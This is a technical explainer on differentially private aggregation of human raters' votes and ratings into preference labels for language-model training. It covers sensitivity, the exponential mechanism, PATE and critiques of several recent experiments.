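If only one rater changes their answer, a vote count changes by at most 1. If the score is instead the average of n raters' ratings of a response, each between 0 and 1, it changes by at most 1/n, because one rating can change by at most 1.

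A response's head-to-head margin against a rival is the number of raters who prefer the response minus the number who prefer the rival. A rater who switches sides lowers one number by 1 and raises the other by 1, which changes the margin by 2, so Δ is 2.

Under the Borda count, raters rank all k responses. A response earns k − 1 points for each first place, k − 2 for each second place and so on down to 0 for last. A rater who moves a response from last to first adds k − 1 points, so Δ grows with the number of responses. If 100 raters all rank A immediately above B, A leads B by 100 points. With four responses, Δ is 3, and at ε = 0.5 A is about 4,200 times as likely to win as B. With 1,000 responses, Δ is 999, and A is only 1.03 times as likely to win, even though every rater prefers it. The error grows as slowly as ln k only for scores whose Δ does not depend on k.

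The table compares these rules with some that let one rater change the score more. The third column gives the largest lead one response can have over another with 100 raters, and the last column gives the resulting odds at ε = 0.5.

| Score of a response | Δ | Largest possible lead | Odds at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of votes | 1 | 100Δ | e^25, about 72 billion to 1 |
| Average rating between 0 and 1 | 1/n | 100Δ | the same |
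| Head-to-head margin | 2 | 100Δ | the same |
| Borda points | k − 1 | 100Δ | the same |
| Median rating | the whole scale if n is odd, half if n is even | 2Δ | 1.65 to 1 |
| Lowest rating from any rater | the whole scale | Δ | 1.28 to 1 |
| Average of rewards with no upper limit | no bound | – | the mechanism does not work |

If the developer multiplies every score by 100, Δ also becomes 100 times as large, so the ratio s/Δ in the exponent and the resulting odds stay the same. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, applied the exponential mechanism to answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They scored each possible answer by the share of respondents who gave it, with Δ = 1/n for n respondents, which produces the same odds as counting respondents with Δ = 1. In a two-way contest,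 scoring by margins also gives the same odds as scoring by vote counts. If A beats B by 60 votes to 40, their margins are +20 and −20, a gap of 40 with Δ = 2. Their vote counts differ by 20 with Δ = 1, so both scores give a lead of 20Δ.

### Mean and median ratings

Qi and colleagues derive Δ for the mean and the median when each of n answers lies between a lowest value L and a highest value U. If one person changes their answer from r to r′, the mean moves by |r − r′|/n. This is largest when the person switches from one end of the scale to the other, so

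Δ for the mean = (U − L)/n.

For the median, let n be an odd number, 2m + 1. If m people answer L and m + 1 answer U, the median is U. When one person switches from U to L, there are m + 1 answers of L and the median becomes L. It has crossed the whole scale, so

Δ for the median = U − L.

When n is even, the median is the average of the two middle answers. If half the people answer L and half answer U, the median is the midpoint of the scale. If one person then switches to the other answer, the median moves to an end of the scale, so Δ is (U − L)/2.

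Suppose 101 raters score a response from 1 to 10, and 50 give it a 1 while 51 give it a 10. If one rater switches from 10 to 1, the median falls from 10 to 1, while the mean falls by about 0.09. A larger panel reduces Δ for the mean but not for the median.

This result is awkward because a single extreme answer usually has little effect on the median, which is why statisticians often prefer it. Qi and colleagues' models learned at least as well from medians as from means, but the amount of randomisation in that comparison did not depend on Δ.

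This difficulty doesn't arise if the developer wants to publish the median rating itself instead of using it as a score. The options are then the points on the scale, and each point's score is minus the number of raters who would have to change their answers to make it the median. One rater can change that number by at most 1. If all 101 raters answer 7, every other point is 51 changes away, and at ε = 0.5 the exponential mechanism almost always picks 7. *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (Fish, Gonczarowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a rank-based score of this kind to choose where to put a public facility.

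### A lone veto

Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom, and response B recommends mixing two products. Ninety-nine raters see nothing wrong and rate B 1. The last rater, a chemist, recognises that the mixture releases a toxic gas and rates B 0. All 100 raters rate response A 1.

A cautious developer might score each response by its lowest rating, so that any rater can veto it. A then scores 1 and B scores 0. But Δ is also 1, since a single rater can lower a response's score from 1 to 0. At ε = 0.5, the mechanism is only e^0.25, or about 1.28, times as likely to pick A as B. It picks A 56 percent of the time and B, the dangerous response, 44 percent.

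Averaging gives a lone objector as much influence as the lowest-rating rule does. A's average is 1 and B's is 0.99, a lead of exactly one Δ, so the odds are again 1.28 to 1. If ten raters had spotted the danger, A would lead by 10Δ and win 92 percent of the time. Under the lowest-rating rule, A would still win only 56 percent of the time, because objections after the first do not change the score.

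Giving objections extra weight fails for the same reason that rescaling does. If each objection cancels ten votes, one rater could withdraw a vote from a response and also object to it, so Δ rises to 11. Even in a contest with no objections, a lead of ten votes would then multiply the odds by 1.26 instead of 12.2.

No other private method can do much better. Compare the chemist's data set with a neighbouring one in which the chemist objects to A instead of B. Let q be the probability of choosing B in the first case and q′ the probability of choosing A in the second, so that both are probabilities of error. In the second case the method chooses B with probability 1 − q′, and differential privacy with δ = 0 requires

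1 − q′ ≤ e^ε × q.

At least one of the two errors must therefore have a probability of 1/(1 + e^ε) or more, which is 38 percent at ε = 0.5. Any method needs an ε of at least 4.6 to reduce both probabilities to 1 percent, and the exponential mechanism with the lowest-rating rule needs 9.2.

Fish and colleagues prove a similar result about placing a facility on a street. Half the residents live at each end, except for one extra person. The location that minimises total travel is the median, which is the end where the extra person lives, so it changes if that person moves to the other end. They show that for every private method, there is an arrangement of residents in which, with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε), someone ends up at least half the street's length further from the facility than under the best non-private choice.

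A critic could conclude that differential privacy discards the judgements that matter most for safety, since the first person to notice a danger may be the only one. This conflict comes from the definition of privacy, so a better choice of score would not remove it. A developer cannot reliably act on one person's answer and also hide it. If the developer reliably rejected B because of one objection, anyone who knew that the other 99 raters had approved it would learn that the chemist had objected.

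One reply is to handle safety objections outside the private vote. If experts check every response before the raters see it, the list of responses doesn't depend on the raters' data, so removing B reveals nothing about them. If raters report a danger themselves, a reviewer can check the claim and remove the response. The removal may reveal that somebody objected, so the developer should tell raters that safety reports lack the protection that votes have. The chemist loses little privacy this way, because a warning about toxic gas reveals little about the person who gives it. An objection on religious or political grounds reveals much more, and a reviewer usually can't settle it by checking a fact, so it makes sense to limit the separate channel to dangers that a reviewer can verify.

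The developer could instead keep objections inside the mechanism and accept a larger ε for them. At ε = 9.2, the lone veto succeeds 99 percent of the time, but the guarantee allows an observer's odds about the chemist's answer to change by a factor of about 9,800. That is hardly any protection, and this ε is added to the ε used for the same rater's vote. Raters would find it easier to understand a channel that is openly not private.

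### Clipping ratings

Some scores have no finite Δ. If raters can give any number as a reward, a single rater can move the average by any amount. Steinke and Steinke (2025) note in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* that sensitivity is often large, infinite or unknown.

The usual remedy is clipping, in which the developer fixes a range from L to U, raises any rating below L to L and lowers any rating above U to U. The average of the clipped ratings has Δ = (U − L)/n. A questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 10 limits the ratings in advance, since a rater who finds one response a hundred times worse than another cannot record that.

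Clipping distorts the average when it changes sincere ratings. Suppose 90 raters give response A a reward of 5 and ten give it 50, while all 100 give response B 7. A's true average is 9.5, higher than B's. The table shows what happens at ε = 0.5.

| Clipping range | A's average | B's average | Δ | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 5.5 | 7 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 0 to 50 | 9.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 78% |
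| 0 to 1,000 | 9.5 | 7 | 10 | 52% |

With a limit of 1,000, clipping changes no ratings, but Δ is so large that the mechanism chooses almost at random. With a limit of 10, Δ is small, but clipping reverses the order of the averages. More raters would fix the first problem but make the second worse, because the mechanism would become even more likely to choose B. Whether B is the wrong choice depends on why ten raters gave such high rewards. They may have exaggerated to get their way, in which case clipping removed a distortion, or A may have been far more useful to them than to the others, in which case clipping hid that difference.

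The developer also has to choose the range without looking at the ratings, or choose it with a differentially private method. If the upper limit were the highest reward anyone gave, one rater could control it. Clipping the outputs of a fitted reward model guarantees only that Δ is no larger than the whole range, because one rater's comparisons can affect the model's predictions for every response.

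When the scoring procedure is too complicated to analyse, the developer can use sample-and-aggregate, which Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011) describe in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*. For example, the developer could divide 100 raters into 20 groups of five, let each group pick a response by any rule, and count each group's choice as one vote. Each rater belongs to only one group and can change only one vote, so Δ is 1. The drawback is that each group's choice is based on only five people's judgements. Steinke and Steinke reduce this drawback by using larger, overlapping groups, but the procedure can then have to run an impractical number of times.

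### Responses with different sensitivities

Raters do not always judge every response. If 100 people rate A and only ten rate B, a single rater can change A's average by 0.01 and B's by 0.1. The standard mechanism has to use the larger sensitivity, 0.1, for both. *Private Selection with Heterogeneous Sensitivities* shows that the privacy guarantee fails if each response gets only as much noise as its own sensitivity requires.

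In its example, one option has sensitivity 0 and always scores 0, so it receives no noise. The other has sensitivity 1 and scores 1/2 on one data set and −1/2 on a neighbouring one. The method adds exponential noise, which is never negative, so the second option always wins on the first data set. On the neighbouring data set, the first option wins with probability 1 − e^(−ε/4), or about 12 percent at ε = 0.5. An observer who sees the first option win therefore knows that the neighbouring data set is the real one.

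The generalised exponential mechanism avoids this by changing the scores first. It compares each option with every rival, dividing the difference in their scores by the sum of their sensitivities and including a penalty for high sensitivity. The option's new score is its worst result in these comparisons, which one person can change by at most 1.

Penalising sensitive options works well when the best option has low sensitivity. When the best option has high sensitivity, *Private Selection with Heterogeneous Sensitivities* found that this method could do worse than choosing at random. In three real selection problems, better options tended to be more sensitive, and a modified version of the method did best. A new response with few ratings could create the same problem, because one rater can change its average a lot and the original method would penalise it for that even if it were the best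 on the list.

### Local and smooth sensitivity

Δ is a maximum over every possible data set, including many that no panel would produce. *Differentially Private Computation of the Gini Index for Income Inequality* (2025) describes the extreme cases that determine the Gini index's sensitivity as practically fictional. Fish and colleagues took a similar view of the residents on their street. They guaranteed privacy for every arrangement but asked for good results only when residents cluster around the median. Under that condition, their private method came close to the best possible result for both total travel and the worst-off resident.

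Local sensitivity measures how much one person could change the score of the data set that the developer actually has:

LS(D) = the largest value of |s(D) − s(D′)| over all neighbours D′ of D.

For the median of an odd number of ratings, the local sensitivity is the larger of the two gaps between the middle rating and the ratings on either side of it. If the three middle ratings are 6, 7 and 7, it is 1, even on a scale from 1 to 10.

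However, the amount of noise can itself reveal a rating. Nissim and colleagues show this with an example, adapted here to raters. Suppose that 101 people use a scale from 0 to 10, with 52 ratings of 0 and 49 of 10. The median is 0 and no single change can move it, so the local sensitivity is 0 and the developer publishes exactly 0. If one person switches from 0 to 10, the median is still 0, but one further switch would move it to 10. The local sensitivity is now 10, so the developer adds a lot of noise. Anyone who knows the other 100 ratings and sees a published figure other than 0 can work out how the last person answered.

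Nissim and colleagues' solution is smooth sensitivity, which cannot change abruptly between neighbouring data sets. Let LS_t(D) be the largest local sensitivity among all the data sets that the developer could reach by changing at most t people's data. Then

S(D) = the largest value of e^(−βt) × LS_t(D) over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Data sets in which one person can change the result a lot still count toward S, but they count less the further they are from the real data. One person's change can multiply or divide S by at most e^β. Nissim and colleagues prove that S is the smallest measure that has this property and never falls below the local sensitivity.

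For n values spread evenly between 0 and 1, they find that releasing the median requires noise of about 1/(ε²n), compared with 1/ε if the noise has to cover the worst case. With 1,000 values and ε = 0.5, the noise is about 0.004 instead of 2, ignoring constant factors.

But S is often hard to compute. *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (2026) describes the direct approach, which is to replace every possible group of t people's data with every possible set of values and find the local sensitivity each time. Nissim and colleagues found a fast way to compute S for the median, but they also constructed functions for which no efficient method is likely to exist.

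Smooth sensitivity does not preserve the chemist's veto either. Nissim and colleagues show that the local sensitivity of a minimum is the larger of the lowest value and the gap between the two lowest values. Response B has one rating of 0 and 99 of 1, so the gap is 1. Response A has no vetoes, so its lowest value is 1, and any one of the 100 raters could still veto it. Both responses therefore already have the maximum local sensitivity.

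### Smooth Noisy Max

If a developer replaces Δ with the smooth sensitivity S in the exponential mechanism, the privacy guarantee can fail. *Differentially Private Selection using Smooth Sensitivity* proves this with an election in which five candidates have 22, 17, 8, 4 and 0 votes. The leader scores 1 and the others score 0, and S is e^(−jε), where j is the leader's margin. At ε = 0.5, the runner-up, five votes behind, wins 4 percent of the time. If the runner-up gains one vote, that rises to almost 10 percent, a factor of about 2.4, but the guarantee allows at most 1.65. The extra vote increases S by 65 percent, which cuts the leader's exponent from 3.0 to 1.8. An earlier private version of random forests, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, had used S in this way.

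The paper's own method, Smooth Noisy Max, is a version of report-noisy-max that adds noise in proportion to S. The noise must come from a distribution that changes little when shifted or stretched. Student's t-distribution gives a guarantee with δ = 0, while Laplace noise needs a small positive δ. According to the paper, the Laplace version is never worse than the exponential mechanism when S is at most Δ/2. The proof compares upper bounds on the two methods' errors, so it establishes a better guarantee but not a smaller error on every data set.

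In the experiments, Smooth Noisy Max usually did better than the methods it was compared with. On a mushroom data set, random forests built with it at ε = 0.01 were as accurate as those built with permute-and-flip at ε = 1. For single decision trees, it improved accuracy by up to 8.58 percent on a survey of long-term care. On a data set of handwritten digits, all the private methods did poorly, because the most common label was only slightly more common than the next and S was close to Δ.

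The paper's formulas for the tree results let S shrink by a factor of e^ε for each vote in the leader's margin. But for Laplace noise, its privacy theorem requires β = ε/(2 ln(2/δ)), a rate 29 times slower when δ is one in a million. If the experiments used the faster rate, they provided less privacy than the stated ε.

Smooth Noisy Max helps little in a vote among 100 raters. Someone can always change their vote, so the smooth sensitivity of a vote count is 1, the same as Δ. The paper gets around this by giving the leader a score of 1 and everyone else 0, but that discards the size of the lead. In the 45/35/20 contest, five changed votes would tie A with B. At ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, that five-vote margin reduces the smooth sensitivity S only to 0.92, and the noise has a scale of about 7 when the scores differ by 1. A would win about 37 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent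 under the ordinary exponential mechanism.

Large surveys that score responses by their median rating are more promising. Suppose raters use a scale from 0 to 10, and no response's median would change even if any 300 people changed their ratings. At the same ε and δ, S is then at most 0.06 and the noise has a scale of about half a point. By contrast, the exponential mechanism, with Δ at 5 or 10, could hardly distinguish the best response from the worst.

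## Turning many raters' votes into one training label

A vote count has a sensitivity of 1, so a panel of 100 can choose a response fairly accurately and still hide each rater's vote. The most direct way to teach a model these choices is to draw one winning response per prompt, store it as a label, and train on the labels without returning to the votes. Researchers first developed this approach with models as the voters.

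### PATE

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) describes Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a method that lets a developer publish a classifier that has learned from sensitive records, such as medical histories. The developer splits the records into non-overlapping groups and trains a separate "teacher" model on each group. The teachers vote on the labels of public examples. For each example, the developer adds Laplace noise to the vote counts and releases only the label with the highest noisy count. The developer then trains a "student" model on the public examples and these labels, and publishes only the student.

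As in sample-and-aggregate, changing one record can change at most one vote per example, no matter how the teachers learn or how badly one of them behaves.

The student is necessary because every answer from the teachers uses up some privacy, so they could not answer the public's questions indefinitely. The teachers may also have memorised records, which an attacker could extract from their parameters. The student needs only a fixed number of labels. Once it has been trained on them, anyone can query it any number of times or inspect its parameters with no further loss of privacy.

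Papernot and colleagues trained 250 teachers on images of handwritten digits and another 250 on photographs of house numbers. The average teacher classified 84 percent of the digits and 83 percent of the house numbers correctly, while the noisy vote got 93 percent of the digits and 88 percent of the house numbers right. The digit student, trained with 100 labels and about 8,900 unlabelled images, reached 98.0 percent accuracy with a privacy guarantee of ε = 2.04 and δ = 1/100,000. A model trained on all the digit data without privacy reached 99.2 percent. The house-number student needed 1,000 labels to reach 90.7 percent with ε = 8.19, compared with 92.8 percent without privacy.

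The paper gives ε = 0.05 for each label, but by its own theorem, Laplace noise with a scale of 20 guarantees only ε = 0.1. For 100 labels, basic composition gives a total of 10, and a sharper general rule gives 5.8. The paper's total of 2.04 is lower because it takes the teachers' agreement into account. When nearly all of them vote the same way, changing one vote hardly affects the odds of each outcome, so the privacy loss is smaller. This total therefore depends on the private records, and the paper reports it without the noise needed to publish it safely.

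The teachers agreed strongly, with the leading label beating the runner-up by an average of more than 150 of the 250 votes, or 60 percent. Noise with a scale of 20 reverses a 150-vote lead about 0.1 percent of the time. If 250 people split 45/35/20 on the basic-income question, the leading response would be ahead by only 25 votes, and the same noise would put the runner-up ahead 23 percent of the time.

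### The procedure with human raters

When people are the voters, the developer does not need teacher models. The procedure for one prompt is:

1. Fix the list of candidate responses before anyone votes.
2. Ask each rater to choose one response.
3. Count the votes and draw one response with the exponential mechanism, or with permute-and-flip, at the chosen ε.
4. Store the prompt, the responses and the drawn label. Delete or lock away the votes and the random numbers.
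5. Train on the stored label in any way.

Suppose the draw picks response A. The developer can turn this label into two DPO pairs, A over B and A over C, and train on them ten times. The developer can also compare learning rates, fit a reward model, reuse the label for next year's model or publish it. All of this is post-processing of a single draw, so the privacy guarantee for the votes stays the same. But when a rater votes on several prompts, each prompt's draw adds to that rater's privacy loss, which the next section covers.

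Post-processing can also correct some of the errors caused by the noise. In *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021), Malek, Mironov and colleagues add noise to each label once and then use the partly trained model to interpret it. Suppose the noisy label from randomised response at ε = 1 is B, but the model gives a 95 percent chance that the rater preferred A. The noisy label multiplies the odds of B by 2.7, which still leaves an 87 percent chance that the rater preferred A. The developer can repeat this calculation as the model improves, because it uses only the noisy label and the model.

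Filtering the prompts can easily break the privacy guarantee. *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) built 1,760 training pairs from a survey in which people chose among three rewritten texts. It kept a winner only if it had a strict majority of at least three votes, and added no noise to the votes. If a developer applied a cut-off like this before a private draw, the votes would still leak. An observer who knew of two votes for a response would learn from the prompt's inclusion that somebody else had voted for it.

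The cut-off therefore has to be private as well. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) added noise to the leading vote count and released a label only if the result passed a threshold, typically 60 to 80 percent of the number of teachers. This reduces the privacy loss, because one-sided votes add the least to it, and drops the labels most likely to be wrong. They also switched from Laplace to Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often. The house-number student then received 3,098 labels instead of 1,000 and reached 91.6 percent accuracy, while ε fell from 8.19 to 4.96. On a task with 150 typographic symbols and 5,000 teachers, the student reached 75.5 percent accuracy at ε = 2.03, compared with 72.4 percent at ε = 4.3 for the original method and 82.2 percent for a model trained without privacy.

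This threshold is less suitable for human raters. When teachers disagree about a digit, some of them are wrong, but raters who disagree about basic income may simply want different things. Response A, with 45 percent of the vote, would usually fall short of a 60 percent threshold, and the prompt would drop out of the training data. A developer who used the threshold throughout would lose many of the contested prompts that CoVal was set up to study.

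*Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) shows when PATE's student learns the right classifier. The teachers must mostly agree with one another, though they need not all be right. This happens if the labels in the private data are not too noisy, for instance if each matches the best classifier's answer with probability 0.6. Without some condition of this kind, the student can remain worse than the best classifier however much data the developer collects. Nothing guarantees such a condition for questions of value, so a label of A shows that the panel preferred response A, but not that A was the right one.

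Human raters must also read each new prompt before labelling it, whereas PATE's teachers can label as many examples as the privacy budget allows. A developer could divide the raters into groups and train a teacher on each group's judgements. Each rater would then influence only one vote per label, even after judging twenty prompts. But if CoVal's 1,000 participants formed 250 groups of four, each teacher would have at most 80 sets of rankings to learn from.

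### What a single label loses

A stored label of A doesn't show whether A won by one vote or by ninety. At ε = 0.5, the exponential mechanism turns the 45/35/20 panel's votes into the label A 92.2 percent of the time and B 7.6 percent. Over many prompts with this split, the leading response would get about twelve labels for every one the runner-up got, although it got only nine votes for every seven. A model trained on the labels could become much more one-sided than the panel.

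A developer who wants to preserve the split among raters can instead store the noisy tally from the Laplace version of report-noisy-max. At ε = 0.5 the noise has a scale of 4 votes, small enough that the tally still shows the panel was divided. The developer can then train the model to match the estimated shares.

*Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem in text generation, where a sentence can have many equally good continuations. If there are ten, each receives only about a tenth of the teachers' votes, and a strict threshold rejects them all. A noisy maximum strongly favours the most popular continuations, so it rarely picks one with half as many votes.

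Their solution is to let the teachers share random numbers when they pick a word. Teachers with identical probabilities then pick the same word, so their votes concentrate on one word in each round, though that word can change between rounds. Each teacher still picks every word with the same probability as before and controls only one vote. Raters could do something similar if the developer published the responses in a random order and asked anyone who likes several equally to vote for the first of them. This would concentrate the votes of indifferent raters without raising the sensitivity.

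*Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning* (2022) extends PATE to cases where several labels are correct, such as when a patient has more than one illness. One of its methods limits how many votes each voter can cast. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews versions of PATE that give people different levels of privacy, including one that gives votes different weights. In a panel of raters, halving the weight of a rater's vote would halve that rater's ε. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) tested a wider family of noise distributions and found that Gaussian noise was close to the best at returning the true winner.

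The exponential mechanism has also replaced the noisy vote in some methods based on PATE. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024), a language model scores the possible next words once for each of many sensitive texts, and the method draws one word from the combined scores. It releases only that word, so it does not have to protect all the probabilities. Protecting them with a standard Gaussian method would have required noise of about 0.53 on numbers between 0 and 1. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) uses the same kind of draw to produce artificial documents for a model to consult in place of private ones.

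### A test on the World Values Survey

In October 2026, Qi and colleagues compared the exponential mechanism with two other methods on real opinion data. They followed the approach of *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024), which gave each of 50 survey questions a single answer per culture. GPT-4 then reworded the questions without changing the answers, which multiplied the training examples.

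Qi and colleagues used 94 questions on subjects such as religion, gender equality and democracy. A language model, GLM-5, reworded each one 20 times. All the rewordings of a question went into the same part of the data, so 75 questions supplied 1,500 training items and 19 supplied 380 test items. The researchers trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, to predict a group's answer from the list of permitted answers. They compared four kinds of training:

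- Without privacy, the label was the median of the survey answers.
- Randomised response started from the same median and sometimes replaced it with another permitted answer.
- The exponential mechanism drew the label directly from the survey answers, scoring each option by the share of respondents who chose it.
- DP-SGD left the labels alone, clipped each example's gradient during training and added noise to the total.

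The error is the average distance between the predicted and target answers, as a fraction of the answer scale. These are the lowest errors on Qwen3.5-9B, also shown as points on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training method | Lowest error | ε at that error | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.0917 | – | 0.83 |
| Randomised response | 0.0891 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.1289 | 32 | 1.16 |
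| DP-SGD | 0.1453 | 512.8 | 1.31 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that protecting the labels works better than DP-SGD, and that randomised response on medians works best. Compared with training without privacy, the exponential mechanism's error was 41 percent higher and DP-SGD's was 58 percent higher. The paper gives 45 and 63 percent because it uses randomised response's error as the baseline.

None of these values of ε offers meaningful protection. At ε = 16, the permitted probability ratio is almost 9 million. With four possible answers, randomised response would change about one label in 3 million, so the 1,500 training labels were almost certainly identical to those used without privacy. The difference between 0.0917 and 0.0891 therefore reflects variation between runs, or the gain from reporting the best of several attempts. On Llama, both label methods beat training without privacy. Qi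 and colleagues suggest that noise may have helped the model generalise, but note that they ran the experiment only once, with a fixed random seed.

### Why equal values of ε were not equal

A deeper problem with the comparison is that the methods hide different things. Randomised response hides the group's aggregated answer, while the exponential mechanism protects one respondent's answer and lets the group's answer show.

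Suppose 900 of 1,000 respondents choose "agree" from four options. At ε = 1, randomised response applied to the group's top answer reports "agree" only 48 percent of the time, because it hides the whole group's opinion, which the developer wants to learn. The exponential mechanism reports "agree" practically every time, because no single respondent could overturn a lead of at least 800 votes.

Qi and colleagues motivate their work with an attacker who tries to work out which region's answers a model learned from. Hiding the group's answer makes sense against this attack, because protecting individual respondents would still leave the region's typical answers visible. For raters who want to keep their own votes secret, the exponential mechanism's guarantee is the relevant one.

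Malek and colleagues give another reason not to compare methods by ε alone. In some of their tests, a version of PATE resisted an attack better than a noisy-label method even though its proven guarantee was much weaker. The proven ε is only an upper limit on the leak, and the limit is tighter for some methods than for others.

In the experiment, randomised response had a lower error than the exponential mechanism at most values of ε, even though the exponential mechanism has an easier task and should have produced better labels at small values. This is partly because the exponential mechanism's score favoured the most common answer, while randomised response started from the median.

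The most common answer and the median can be far apart. Suppose 101 people answer on a scale from 1 to 10, with 31 choosing 1 and 14 choosing each number from 5 to 9. The most common answer is 1, but the median is 6. At ε = 1, the exponential mechanism would pick 1 about 99.9 percent of the time, accurately selecting the most common answer when the target should be the median. Qi and colleagues found that, even without privacy, models trained on the most common answer did substantially worse than those trained on medians. As ε grew, the exponential mechanism's error approached that of training on the most common answer, and they name this mismatch as a likely cause of its poor result.

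The score described earlier for publishing a median rating would remove the mismatch, because it ranks each point by how many people would have to change their answers to make it the median. In the example, 5 is six changes away from being the median and 7 is nine. At ε = 1, the mechanism would pick 6 about 94 percent of the time and otherwise almost always 5 or 7. The experiment didn't test this version, which would have been the fair comparison with randomised response on medians.

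The rewordings may also have helped randomised response. Qi and colleagues describe randomised response as changing each record's label separately, and they count the expected changes over all 1,500 records, so each question's label would appear in 20 noisy copies. With four options at ε = 1, on average about 9.5 of the copies would have the true label and 3.5 would have each of the others, so the model could usually learn the right one. But 20 copies reveal much more about the label than one does. The paper's definition of neighbouring data sets covers only one reworded record, so by basic composition the guarantee for the question's label is 20ε. The exponential mechanism appears to have drawn its label before the rewording, in which case one bad draw would have put the same wrong label on all 20 copies.

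### How many people answered?

The paper doesn't report the number of respondents per question, which determines how much noise the exponential mechanism needs. At ε = 1, the formula gives an option that trails by 50 votes about one 70-billionth of the leader's weight (e^−25). According to *WorldValuesBench* (2024), the survey's latest wave had 94,728 participants in 64 countries or territories, an average of 1,480 each, and a 50-vote lead in a group of that size is only 3.4 percentage points.

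Qi and colleagues report that the error kept falling until ε was around 10 and was lowest at ε = 32. If each label had summarised a country's full sample, raising ε above 1 would have made little difference, because the mechanism would already have found the most common answer to nearly every question.

Very small samples could explain this. A one-vote lead over a single rival gives the leader a 62 percent chance at ε = 1 and a 99.3 percent chance at ε = 10. A coding mistake could also explain it. If the program scored options by their shares of the vote but used a sensitivity of 1 instead of 1/n, a lead of 20 percentage points would give odds of only 2.7 to 1 at ε = 10. Variation between training runs may also have contributed. Without the sample sizes, the experiment is weak evidence about how the exponential mechanism performs on a large panel.

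A second test used GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered multiple-choice questions. The aim was to match the whole distribution of answers, with a similarity of 1 meaning a perfect match. Training without privacy raised the similarity from 0.686 to 0.843. Randomised response reached 0.748 at ε = 1 and 0.836 at ε = 5, while the exponential mechanism needed an ε above 10 to match training without privacy. Models trained with a large ε gave the leading answer too high a probability, averaging 0.75 when the human figure was 0.58. Under strong privacy, the noise pushed this average below 0.51, which was slightly too low.

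### Ranking many responses from noisy scores

A developer can get many preference pairs from one private release of scores instead of holding a separate private vote for each pair. *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes POPri, a method that collects scores for thousands of texts in a single release. POPri trains a language model to write artificial text that resembles the private text on people's devices. The developer then uses the artificial text to train a small model that fits on a phone.

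In each round, a server writes ten texts for each of 1,800 prompts and sends the devices a numerical summary of each text's meaning. Each device calculates each text's average similarity to its owner's writing. It then clips the vector of 18,000 scores to length 1 and adds Gaussian noise. A cryptographic protocol lets the server see only the combined scores. For each prompt, the server takes the highest-scoring text as the preferred response and the fifth-highest as the rejected one, and trains on these pairs with DPO.

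Pairing the best text with the fifth-best was a compromise. The lowest-scoring text was often so unlike the private data that the model learned little from the pair, and the second-best was so close to the best that noise could reverse their order. The similarity measure also mattered, because earlier methods counted how many private texts were closest to each artificial one. This often gave all ten texts for a prompt a score of zero, which made the choice between them essentially random.

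Hou and colleagues measured how often the small model predicted the next word or word fragment correctly. They compared POPri with Private Evolution and federated training. Private Evolution puts the best-scoring texts into the next prompt instead of training on pairs. In federated training, devices train the small model themselves and send noisy updates. The private methods in the table used ε = 1.

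| Method | Biology abstracts | Parliamentary speeches |
|---|---|---|
| No training on private data | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| Best federated method | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Private Evolution | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| POPri | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Training on private data without privacy | 72.2% | 74.5% |

For the abstracts, POPri closed 69 percent of the accuracy gap between using no private data and using private data without privacy protection. For the speeches, it closed 48 percent. Raising ε to 7 did not improve its accuracy. Training for too many rounds made the artificial text less realistic, so the developer has to stop early.

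The guarantee covers everything on one device, because clipping limits the device's whole list of scores. Hou and colleagues put the sensitivity at 1, which is right if neighbouring data sets differ only in whether one device's data is included. Replacing that data with someone else's could change the total by up to 2, so protecting against replacement would need twice as much noise for the same ε.

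No person judged any of these texts, and a text can resemble someone's writing without that person approving of it as a response. But the method could use human ratings just as easily. Each rater could score many responses, and the developer could clip each rater's whole list of scores, add noise to the total and build pairs from the ranking. Raters could still judge only the responses they were given. Hou and colleagues describe the same problem for people who write in Spanish when the server's model produces only English, because their devices have to rank texts that may all be irrelevant to them.

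### One rater per comparison

The exponential mechanism's advantage comes from pooling votes, so it disappears when only one rater judges each comparison. The response that the rater chose scores 1, the other scores 0, and Δ is 1. The standard formula therefore picks the rater's true choice with probability

e^(ε/2) / (e^(ε/2) + 1).

This is the formula for randomised response with ε/2 in place of ε. At ε = 1, the exponential mechanism keeps the rater's choice 62.2 percent of the time, compared with 73.1 percent for randomised response.

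The loss comes entirely from the 2 in the mechanism's formula. A single vote doesn't need the 2, and without it the mechanism is ordinary randomised response. With it, the true probability ratio at ε = 1 is only 1.65, although the guarantee permits 2.72. If raters are almost evenly divided, the developer would need about 3.6 times as many comparisons to estimate their preferences as accurately as with randomised response. This factor approaches four as ε gets smaller.

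*Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) proves more broadly that, for certain scores, the exponential mechanism is equivalent to a generalised randomised response followed by post-processing. For a single rater, randomised response is also safer, because the rater's device can apply it before the developer sees the vote.

The table shows how quickly pooling begins to raise the chance of picking the right response when ε = 1, there are two responses, and every rater prefers the same one. Under randomised response, the developer takes the majority of the noisy votes.

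| Raters | Exponential mechanism | Permute-and-flip | Randomised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 69.7% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 88.8% | 82.2% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 95.9% | 87.6% |

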